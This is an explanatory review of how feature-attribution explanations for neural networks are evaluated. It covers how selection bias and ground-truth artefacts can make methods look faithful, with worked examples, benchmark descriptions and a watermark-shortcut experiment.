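# Selection bias and ground-truth artefacts that make AI explanations appear valid

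## What explanations claim and how a test of them can mislead

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced a given output. It is needed because a modern neural network computes its output using millions of learned numbers, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Explanations can be rules, sentences or comparable past cases, but the most common kind in the paper's review of the field was a set of scores for the features of the input.

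A feature attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for how much it counted towards the model's output. For an image, these numbers form a heatmap called a saliency map, usually laid over the picture. The heatmap is a factual claim about one particular model. If it highlights the lesion in a chest scan, the claim is that the lesion affected this model's output, which can be false even when the lesion is real and the diagnosis is correct.

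### How the methods arrive at their scores

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one input value moved slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where this breaks down with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is the only thing that raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input meant to stand for the absence of information (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

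$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), so in the one-variable case the score for x is the whole difference, 1.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payout among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Because the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, practical versions approximate this average.

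Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until all of it is assigned to the input features. The result can depend on how the network was built. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two successive linear layers, which an engineer can multiply together into one without changing any output. Methods of this family can still give the two versions different attributions.

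Two further methods, Grad-CAM and occlusion, are used mainly on images. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the first in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces many small maps, each recording where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. On the networks in that paper, the resulting grid was 14 by 14 cells, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's answer to "tennis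 ball".

Attention differs slightly from the other explanation methods because the model computes the scores itself. Many language models assign weights that set how much the representation of each word depends on the other words, and researchers have displayed these weights as explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) recount that the field first assumed attention was inherently interpretable, and that later work cast doubt on this. They advise treating any claim of inherent interpretability as unproven until somebody tests it.

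These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. The Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who raise the example, concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Part of the difficulty, then, is that "how much did this feature count?" has more than one reasonable meaning, even when no neural network is involved.

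### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it matches the reason people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often conflating the two. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge now believes something untrue about how the model made the forecast.

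Better performance by people who see explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would, by design, be a false claim about the model.

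A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If a network has learned a nonsensical rule from flawed data, a faithful explanation will be nonsensical too, and someone looking at the heatmap cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. A test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the butterfly would penalise the method for this, though the leaf may well have helped the network.

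Researchers can check an ordinary prediction against a known answer, such as whether a scan came from a patient with the disease. They also score an explanation against a reference answer, called the ground truth, but for a trained network the true one is usually unknown. A researcher who holds the network can inspect every weight and trace every multiplication, but still lacks a translation of that arithmetic into reasons a person could check. Anyone who had that translation would use it as the explanation, a difficulty that Mucsányi and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

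Asking experts does not solve this problem, because a radiologist's outline of the disease records where the radiologist would look. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the true explanation depends on the model, but a comparison of heatmaps with such outlines takes its reference only from the image and the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a stricter conclusion, that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality or human-provided reference answers.

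Researchers are left with indirect evidence. They delete the pixels an explanation marks as important, or alter the model, and observe what changes. The next section covers what each kind of test assumes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that none of the empirical tests considered could distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of altering the data. Nearly a decade later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

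Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the input than keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. That seems right, but it makes the choice of inputs for the measurement more important.

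### One hundred scans

Suppose a model reads 100 scans, all of which show a lesion that experts have outlined. In 60 of them the model relies on the lesion. In the other 40 it relies on a hospital marker, a small token that staff at one site leave in the corner of the picture. The marker predicts disease because that site treats sicker patients. Suppose also that somebody knows which feature the model relied on in each scan, which never happens in practice.

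Suppose one explanation method highlights the lesion in every scan, whatever the model did, so it could be a lesion detector with no connection to the model. A second method is perfectly faithful and highlights the lesion in 60 scans and the marker in 40.

| Scans in the test | Method | Agrees with the experts | Right about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Always highlights the lesion | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
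| All 100 | Perfectly faithful | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Only the 60 where the model relies on the lesion | Always highlights the lesion | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Only the 60 where the model relies on the lesion | Perfectly faithful | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

On the full set, agreement with the experts ranks the methods in the wrong order. The first method gets a perfect score for matching the expert outline without using the model, while the second scores lower because it reports the marker, which is what a hospital would most need to know. This is a ground-truth artefact, a property of the reference answer or the test data that lets an explanation score well without being faithful. Researchers sometimes build the reference into the data or the model instead of asking experts to draw it, and such references can have the same defect.

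Cutting the test down to 60 scans introduces a different fault. Both methods now score 100%, even in the last column, where the reference is the truth about the model. A more accurate reference would not help, because the test no longer includes the cases on which the methods differ. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the cases, datasets or models tested do not represent those the claim is about. The first method's faithfulness score equals the share of lesion cases in the test. With 60 lesion cases and 10 marker cases, it would be right in 60 of 70, or about 86%. With the 40 marker cases alone, it would be right in none, though it would still agree perfectly with the experts.

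A careful researcher might end up with the 60 as the test set without cheating, either by dropping every scan with a visible token as a contaminated image or by keeping only those on which the model seemed to behave sensibly. Either choice sounds like good practice, but it adds 40 percentage points to the first method's score, a difference called the selection gap in later sections.

Unlike the network in this example, a real network will often use both the lesion and the marker, in proportions that vary from scan to scan, so whether an explanation is right about the model becomes a matter of degree. This makes the numbers less clear-cut, but both faults remain.

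### How often researchers have tested explanations at all

The weakest common form of evidence is a handful of examples that look convincing. The authors choose the cases, and the reader's own expectation serves as the reference answer, so both faults can occur at once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* cites an example from the original Integrated Gradients paper, which said that the attributions for a German translation made intuitive sense because "und" was mostly attributed to "and". Mucsányi and colleagues object that the network might have used some other cue for the word, and they call the inference confirmation bias.

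Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only examples as evidence. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a user study (a paper could do both). Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or roughly 16 papers in seven years.

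The quantitative tests were also often narrow. The review lists twelve properties that a good explanation might have, counting faithfulness and plausibility separately, and 73 of the 312 papers measured only one, often plausibility. Practice was improving, though. Over the period, the share of papers relying on examples alone fell and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The reviewers didn't read the papers' appendices, so they may have missed some tests.

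*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a newer study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports a much worse figure. The team collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from Scopus, a database of research literature, then searched them for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people. That is 54% of the papers that mentioned human testing and 0.7% of the whole. Suh recalls in the laboratory's account of the project that the group had expected 30 or 40%.

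The search behind the 0.7% figure covered only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed user studies reported only in the body of a paper. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, which suggests a substantial undercount. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But their denominator also includes papers that merely apply an existing method. The 22% in the earlier review covers papers that introduced a method at selective conferences, and it is based on people reading those papers. For new methods at leading venues, about one in five is probably the better guide.

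The two counts also concern different claims. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* treats tests with people as the gold standard, which they surely are for the claim that an explanation is understandable. But such tests cannot show that an explanation is faithful, as the random-punctuation system shows. A paper with no human test might have examined faithfulness thoroughly by other means, and it would still score zero in the Lincoln count.

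Including participants does not guarantee much either. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with a plainly worse alternative that had grammatical errors or faulty logic. Choosing such a weak alternative is itself a selection problem. Pičulin and colleagues find that most user studies lack a baseline or a placebo explanation, meaning one with no real connection to the model. Without a placebo, a study of the 100 scans could report that doctors found the always-lesion heatmaps clear and helpful, without revealing that the heatmaps had never depended on the model.

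## Four views of what shows an explanation to be right

Researchers have proposed four kinds of evidence that an explanation is right, besides user studies, which cannot show that a heatmap accurately describes the model. An explanation might count as right because it matches what experts marked, because it recovers an answer built into the data or the model, because removing what it highlights changes the output, or because it passes the checks statisticians apply to any estimate. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and many papers report two kinds of evidence.

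### Agreement with experts

The case for using experts is strongest in medicine. A radiologist who receives a heatmap with a diagnosis will look where the map is brightest, and can confirm the disease in seconds if it is there. If the bright spot is on a hospital marker in the corner, the tool has failed. Whether the network or the attribution method caused the error matters little to the hospital, which uses the two together. A clinical tool must point to the disease, and on real scans an expert's outline is usually the best available record of where the disease is.

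People who score explanations this way also assume that an accurate model predicts for the intended reason, which is therefore a fair reference for its explanations. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes this assumption. It is often reasonable. For example, a network that finds tumours in scans from many different hospitals has few ways of doing so without looking at tumours. In the catalogue, agreement with people still counts as plausibility. "Fidelity", its word for faithfulness, applies only when the data-generating process uniquely determines the reference.

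The simplest measure is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A researcher picks a category of object present in a photograph, finds the single highest point of the saliency map for that category, and counts a hit if the point lies on such an object and a miss if it does not:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

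The final score is the average over categories. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to make the test fair to coarse heatmaps. The game is trivial when one large object fills the photograph, so they also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On the difficult photographs from one standard dataset, their best method scored 72.3%, while always pointing at the centre scored 42.6%.

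The pointing game ignores everything except the peak of the map. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions, dividing the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an expert outlines 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 80, and 60 of those fall inside the outline. The two regions together cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 0.5, a common pass mark. A method can do well in the pointing game and badly on IoU. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". It scored highest in the pointing game, but when the researchers drew boxes around its highlighted regions, 57.0% of the boxes failed to reach an IoU of 0.5, compared with 38.7% for the version without the subtraction. The subtraction tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object,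 so the box can be too small even when the method points to the right place.

For text, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the snippets that support the correct answer. In a film review, the rationale might be "a complete waste of two hours". A predicted snippet counts as a match if its IoU with a marked one, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), exceeds 0.5. The benchmark reports F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted snippets that match) and recall (the share of marked snippets found) into one number between 0 and 1. It also reports F1 for individual tokens. When a method scores every token instead of selecting snippets, the benchmark reports AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every cut-off.

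Human annotators agree fairly well on which evidence supports an answer. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the answer, so the team collected exhaustive markings for some test sets. Without them, a method would lose points for finding good evidence that the annotator had not marked.

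### Known answers by construction

Researchers who make the data themselves, and sometimes the network too, are more likely than an outside expert to know in advance what the network used. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth compare this to laboratory research, where the experimenter controls every variable and can trace an effect to its cause. A method that works on artificial pictures may still fail on scans. But people have little reason to trust a method on a hard case if it gets a simple, known one wrong.

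CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-drawn scenes of coloured solids, with questions such as what colour the small cube is. The objects needed to answer the question serve as the ground truth. A common score for such data is the share of the attribution that lands on the right features:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here s is the non-negative attribution of each pixel, and G is the set of pixels belonging to the right objects. If the small cube receives 45 of the 60 units of attribution, the share is 0.75. G follows from the rule that generated the question and its answer, unlike an outline drawn by a doctor.

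FunnyBirds goes a step further and measures importance on the trained network. Its images show 50 invented bird species, each a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, against random backgrounds. Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird again without its beak. Hesse and colleagues also put birds with missing parts into the training set, so a beakless bird is nothing unusual for the network. They take the fall in the network's score for the correct species as the beak's true importance, do the same for the other parts, and check whether the explanation ranks the five parts in the same order:

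$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

SD stands for single deletion, N is the number of images and ρ is the rank correlation for one image. ρ runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The formula rescales the average to between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. Other protocols in the benchmark test whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species and whether the explanation avoids highlighting irrelevant parts.

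Hesse and colleagues base their "ground truth" on an assumed, simplified model that processes each part separately, because the full causal structure is the network itself, which nobody can understand in full. They acknowledge that the real network may not work that way.

Another option is to build the network by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *XAI-Units* that a reference derived from the data may not fit the trained network, because an imperfect network can learn something else. Their benchmark therefore pairs each synthetic table with a network whose weights the researchers set themselves. It is named after unit tests in software engineering, which each check one behaviour. In one network, a category determines how much a number counts, as when salary counts differently towards a credit score for older and younger clients. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a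 second, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug against fever.

Suppose such a network multiplies salary by 2 for older clients and by 0.5 for younger ones. For a younger client with a salary of 10, the salary contributes 5. A method that reports 20 has applied the weight for older clients, and the error comes from the method, not the network. The usual score on these tables is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the reported and expected attributions. Lee and colleagues do not claim an expected attribution for every case. For general logical formulas, for example, they use indirect measures instead of reference scores, even though they know every weight in the network.

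### Behaviour under removal

Most networks that people want explained are neither hand-built nor trained on invented birds. Supporters of removal tests say that the network can serve as its own reference if we remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. A human-drawn box, like the one around the butterfly, can give a faithful heatmap a low score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE* that leaving people out makes the evaluation "more fair and true to the classifier's own view".

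Petsiuk and colleagues propose two measures. For deletion, they remove pixels in order from most to least important and plot the probability of the predicted class. For insertion, they start with an image stripped of detail and restore pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under its curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(x_{-t})\, dt \qquad\qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p(x_{+t})\, dt$$

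In these formulas, p is the probability of the class, and x₋ₜ and x₊ₜ are the images after a fraction t of the pixels are removed or restored, respectively. With a good explanation, the probability drops sharply early in deletion, giving a small area, and recovers early in insertion, giving a large one.

Deletion and insertion tests need a rule for what replaces a missing pixel. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value rather than blurring, because a good network can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start with a blurred image, because on a plain canvas the network might classify an oval patch of restored pixels as a balloon.

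DeYoung and colleagues apply the same idea to text, using two measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Both measures start with the probability that the model m gives to its predicted class j on the full text x. Comprehensiveness subtracts the probability of j with the rationale r removed, so a high value suggests that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency subtracts the probability of j on the rationale alone, so a value near zero suggests that the rationale was enough for the prediction.

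Suppose a model reads a film review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. Without the phrase "superb acting" the probability is 0.35, and with that phrase alone it is 0.85. The phrase has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good scores.

For a method that scores every token, the benchmark repeats the removal with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Say the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.30:

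| Tokens removed | Probability left | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Top 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 10% | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Top 20% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Top 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The falls add up to 1.38. The formula also counts the step at which nothing is removed, so the divisor is six and the comprehensiveness score is 0.23. A reader cannot tell from this number alone whether the explanation is good, because deleting half a review at random would also cause a fall. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report the same score for random rankings. On their film reviews, random rankings scored 0.058. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input, scored 0.187.

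A network may also misclassify a damaged input because it has never seen one like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they removed 90% of the pixels at random. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in accuracy had therefore come from the unfamiliarity of the damaged photographs, and much less from lost information.

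Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the top share with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. If A(t) is the accuracy with the top t per cent removed, the quantity of interest is

$$A(0) - A(t)$$

and a good method makes it grow quickly. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues run the procedure with random pixels and with a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. The procedure is expensive: with 18 methods, three datasets, five levels of removal and five networks for each combination, their design called for 1,350 training runs. It also has critics, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurriness biases the scores.

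### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 unrelated regions at the usual 5% threshold should produce about 50 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who explain neural networks risk similar mistakes and should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data.

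On this view, researchers should meet roughly the same reporting standards as a clinical trial. The result should beat a null model, such as the same network with random weights, and be reported with its uncertainty. In the example of the 100 scans, the method that always highlighted the lesion was right about the model in 60. If those scans were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, and a rival method that scored 65% on a similar sample would not clearly be better.

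The paper also gives a general formula for how wrong an explanation is. It treats an explanation e as a simpler stand-in for the network, and asks how well the stand-in predicts the answers to questions about the network:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[ D(q(C),\, S_e(q)) \big]$$

Here q is a question, such as how the output changes when the marker is covered, and μ describes which questions matter and how often each comes up. The correct answer for the network is q(C), the answer implied by the explanation is Sₑ(q), and D measures the difference. Suppose an explanation implies that covering the lesion will lower the probability of disease by 0.6 and that covering the marker will not change it. The probability actually falls by 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. The errors are 0.1 and 0.3, so if the two questions count equally, L is 0.2. Many existing scores are special cases of this formula,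 with the questions and the measure of error fixed by convention.

Several explanations can have the same error. Suppose the lesion alone, or the marker alone, is enough to keep the diagnosis at 90%. If a researcher only asks whether one region suffices, "it used the lesion" and "it used the marker" do equally well, and running the same test on more scans will not distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such a task non-identifiable. The researcher should then report both explanations or ask a richer set of questions, such as what happens when both regions are covered. The proposal excludes exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what users understand.

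### Two meanings of a correct attribution

These views also conceal a disagreement about what an attribution should report. One definition says that a feature deserves credit if changing it changes the model's output. Removal tests follow this definition, and so do the hand-built networks. Stefan Haufe and colleagues argue for a different requirement, which they call the statistical association property: a method may give a feature credit only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, meaning the thing the model is supposed to predict. In symbols, with s for the attribution, X for the feature and Y for the target:

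$$s_i \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y \mid X_i) \neq P(Y)$$

The two definitions conflict over suppressors. For example, sensor A in a clinic records a signal of the disease plus electrical hum from the room, and sensor B records only the hum. A model that computes A − B gets the clean signal. If B rises by 1, the output falls by 1, so B deserves credit under the output definition. But B has no association with the disease, so it must get no credit under the association property.

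Haufe and colleagues worry that a researcher who sees B highlighted may conclude that it measures something about the disease and go looking for a biological cause. That is a real risk when people use explanations to make discoveries about the world. But an engineer who wants to know what will happen if sensor B breaks needs to see B highlighted, because the model's diagnoses will go wrong without it. The association property also only rules out credit for features that aren't associated with the disease. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it, and so could a method that gave credit to an associated feature the model ignores.

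This difference affects how people read experiments. To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues made a small dataset with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label. All 16 shared a common source of noise. They treated a ranking that put the other twelve features first as the worst possible. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of that test. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. But because the twelve share the noise, a linear model can use them to cancel it, just as A − B does. If the original model did so, it depended on them, and the early fall correctly reflected that. Testing without retraining comes closer to measuring what this model uses, while retraining comes closer to measuring where the data hold information about the label.

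### Judging explanations by their use

*Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) lists the idea of a single "true explanation" among the fallacies that hold the field back. If a heatmap misses a tumour that an expert outlined, the mismatch may reveal a fault in the model. A decision can also have several equally valid explanations. Biecek and Samek accept ground truth in tightly controlled settings such as CLEVR-XAI, which Samek helped create, but consider it potentially misleading in real applications.

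Biecek and Samek propose instead that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ for a patient, a radiologist and the model's developer. They divide explanations by purpose into BLUE and RED. BLUE explanations are for people affected by a decision and concern responsibility, law, trust and ethics. RED explanations are for developers who research, explore and debug models, and they think the field has neglected this kind. For example, if a model predicts the risk of dying from Covid-19 to help set vaccination priorities, a patient might want a reason to accept the prediction, while a developer would want to find the patients for whom it is wrong.

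This changes what counts as a good test. Biecek and Samek object when reviewers demand user studies of tools that only developers will see, and note that a study with medical students may be weak evidence about expert radiologists. They also see no point in looking for one best method, because different methods address slightly different questions. They recommend that developers combine several methods and compare models that are equally accurate but behave differently.

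This view is persuasive when the explanation is only a lead. If a heatmap draws a developer's attention to the hospital marker, the developer can cover the marker and see what happens. The finding then rests on that experiment, even if the heatmap wasn't faithful. The weakness is that an explanation can fail to provide a lead when one is needed. A method that always highlights the lesion would give the developer no reason to look at the marker, and the model would appear not to rely on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related objection to the pragmatic position, which is that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

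### Where the views part

A researcher's choice between these views can determine which method they recommend. For the same trained model on the film reviews in *ERASER*, attention weights agreed better with the human markings than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Every view assumes that an attribution method responds to what the network learned, but the method might respond to edges and bright objects that stand out in the picture anyway. An explanation might match an expert's outline because it reflects the model's reasoning, or only because lesions tend to occur in the same part of a scan. When researchers plant a feature, training might not make the network use it, which is why Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand. In removal tests, a method might score well because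 it finds the features that mattered, or because its choice of which features to hide or show gives the label away.

The choice of cases matters under all four views. DFKI's catalogue repeats a recommendation to test explanations only on inputs that the model classifies correctly and with confidence, so that the model's errors do not affect the score. Hesse and colleagues likewise exclude misclassified birds from one of their protocols. Both rules are sensible ways to isolate the quality of an explanation, but so was keeping only the 60 scans on which the model seemed to work properly. A confidence interval would not reveal any resulting selection bias, because it describes the uncertainty of a random sample, and those 60 scans were not chosen at random.

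Whether an IoU of 0.5 or a comprehensiveness of 0.23 counts as high, and how much evidence it gives about a trained network, depends on what the same method would score on a network with random weights.

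## Do attributions show what the model learned or what stands out in the input?

The best-known evidence that attributions reveal what a model has learned comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very well. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a kind of copyright watermark, in that corner.

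The researchers then checked the finding without the heatmap. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". They called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

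The case became a standard argument for explainable AI. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses it to show that explanations can expose such models, and adds that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had missed the tags for years. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still cites it as a precedent, and says the tag let the classifier identify horses "almost perfectly". The tag could not have done that, because it was on only a fifth of the pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the classifier's heatmaps into groups, they also found groups in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider or on the hurdles around them.

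The cutting and pasting shows that the classifier used the tag, and would have shown it even if the heatmap had been wrong. But this case doesn't establish how often LRP highlights a conspicuous tag that a model ignores. The neural network's heatmap is somewhat reassuring because it highlighted the horse and rider. However, the two classifiers are so different that LRP needs separate rules for each, so the difference between the heatmaps might come from the rules. A cleaner test would be to train the same kind of network several times, with a tag that helps predict the class in only some of the runs.

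### One watermark, three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this test with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data, two of which had a watermark (a translucent logo with some text) on some of the pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the answer. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it didn't help tell cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split.

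They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. AUROC is given below as a percentage, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect network scores 100.

| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
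| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the answer, so they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well everywhere. If attributions show what a network has learned, they should differ between the two groups.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. Integrated Gradients and LRP are familiar from the first section, and LRP appears twice, as the variants LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, which redistribute the score by slightly different rules. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values using gradients. Deconvolution sends the output signal back through the network and keeps only its positive part at each step. To see how much a method emphasised the watermark, they calculated its relative importance:

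$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here a is the attribution of each pixel, W is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels and D is the total number of pixels, 16,384. A ratio of 1 means that watermark pixels get the same attribution, on average, as pixels in the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that they get twice as much, so the watermark, which covers 12% of the picture, receives about 24% of the attribution.

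The researchers calculated the same ratio for two baselines that do not use a network. One was a Laplace filter, which detects edges, and the other was the raw picture, with the brightness of each pixel treated as its importance. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
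| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw picture (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

For the same cats without the watermark, the five methods gave values between 0.99 and 1.24. Someone looking at the heatmaps would correctly suspect the confounded network of using a shortcut, but would also suspect the balanced network, and would have the strongest grounds to suspect the network that had never seen a watermark. The pattern was the same for dog pictures and when the experiment was repeated with the watermark in varying positions.

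Pictures without the watermark give another sign that the ratios do not track the shortcut. When the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is also a clue, because a picture without it is probably a cat. That region is therefore useful to a confounded network in every picture. But when the watermark was absent, all five methods gave the region only about average importance.

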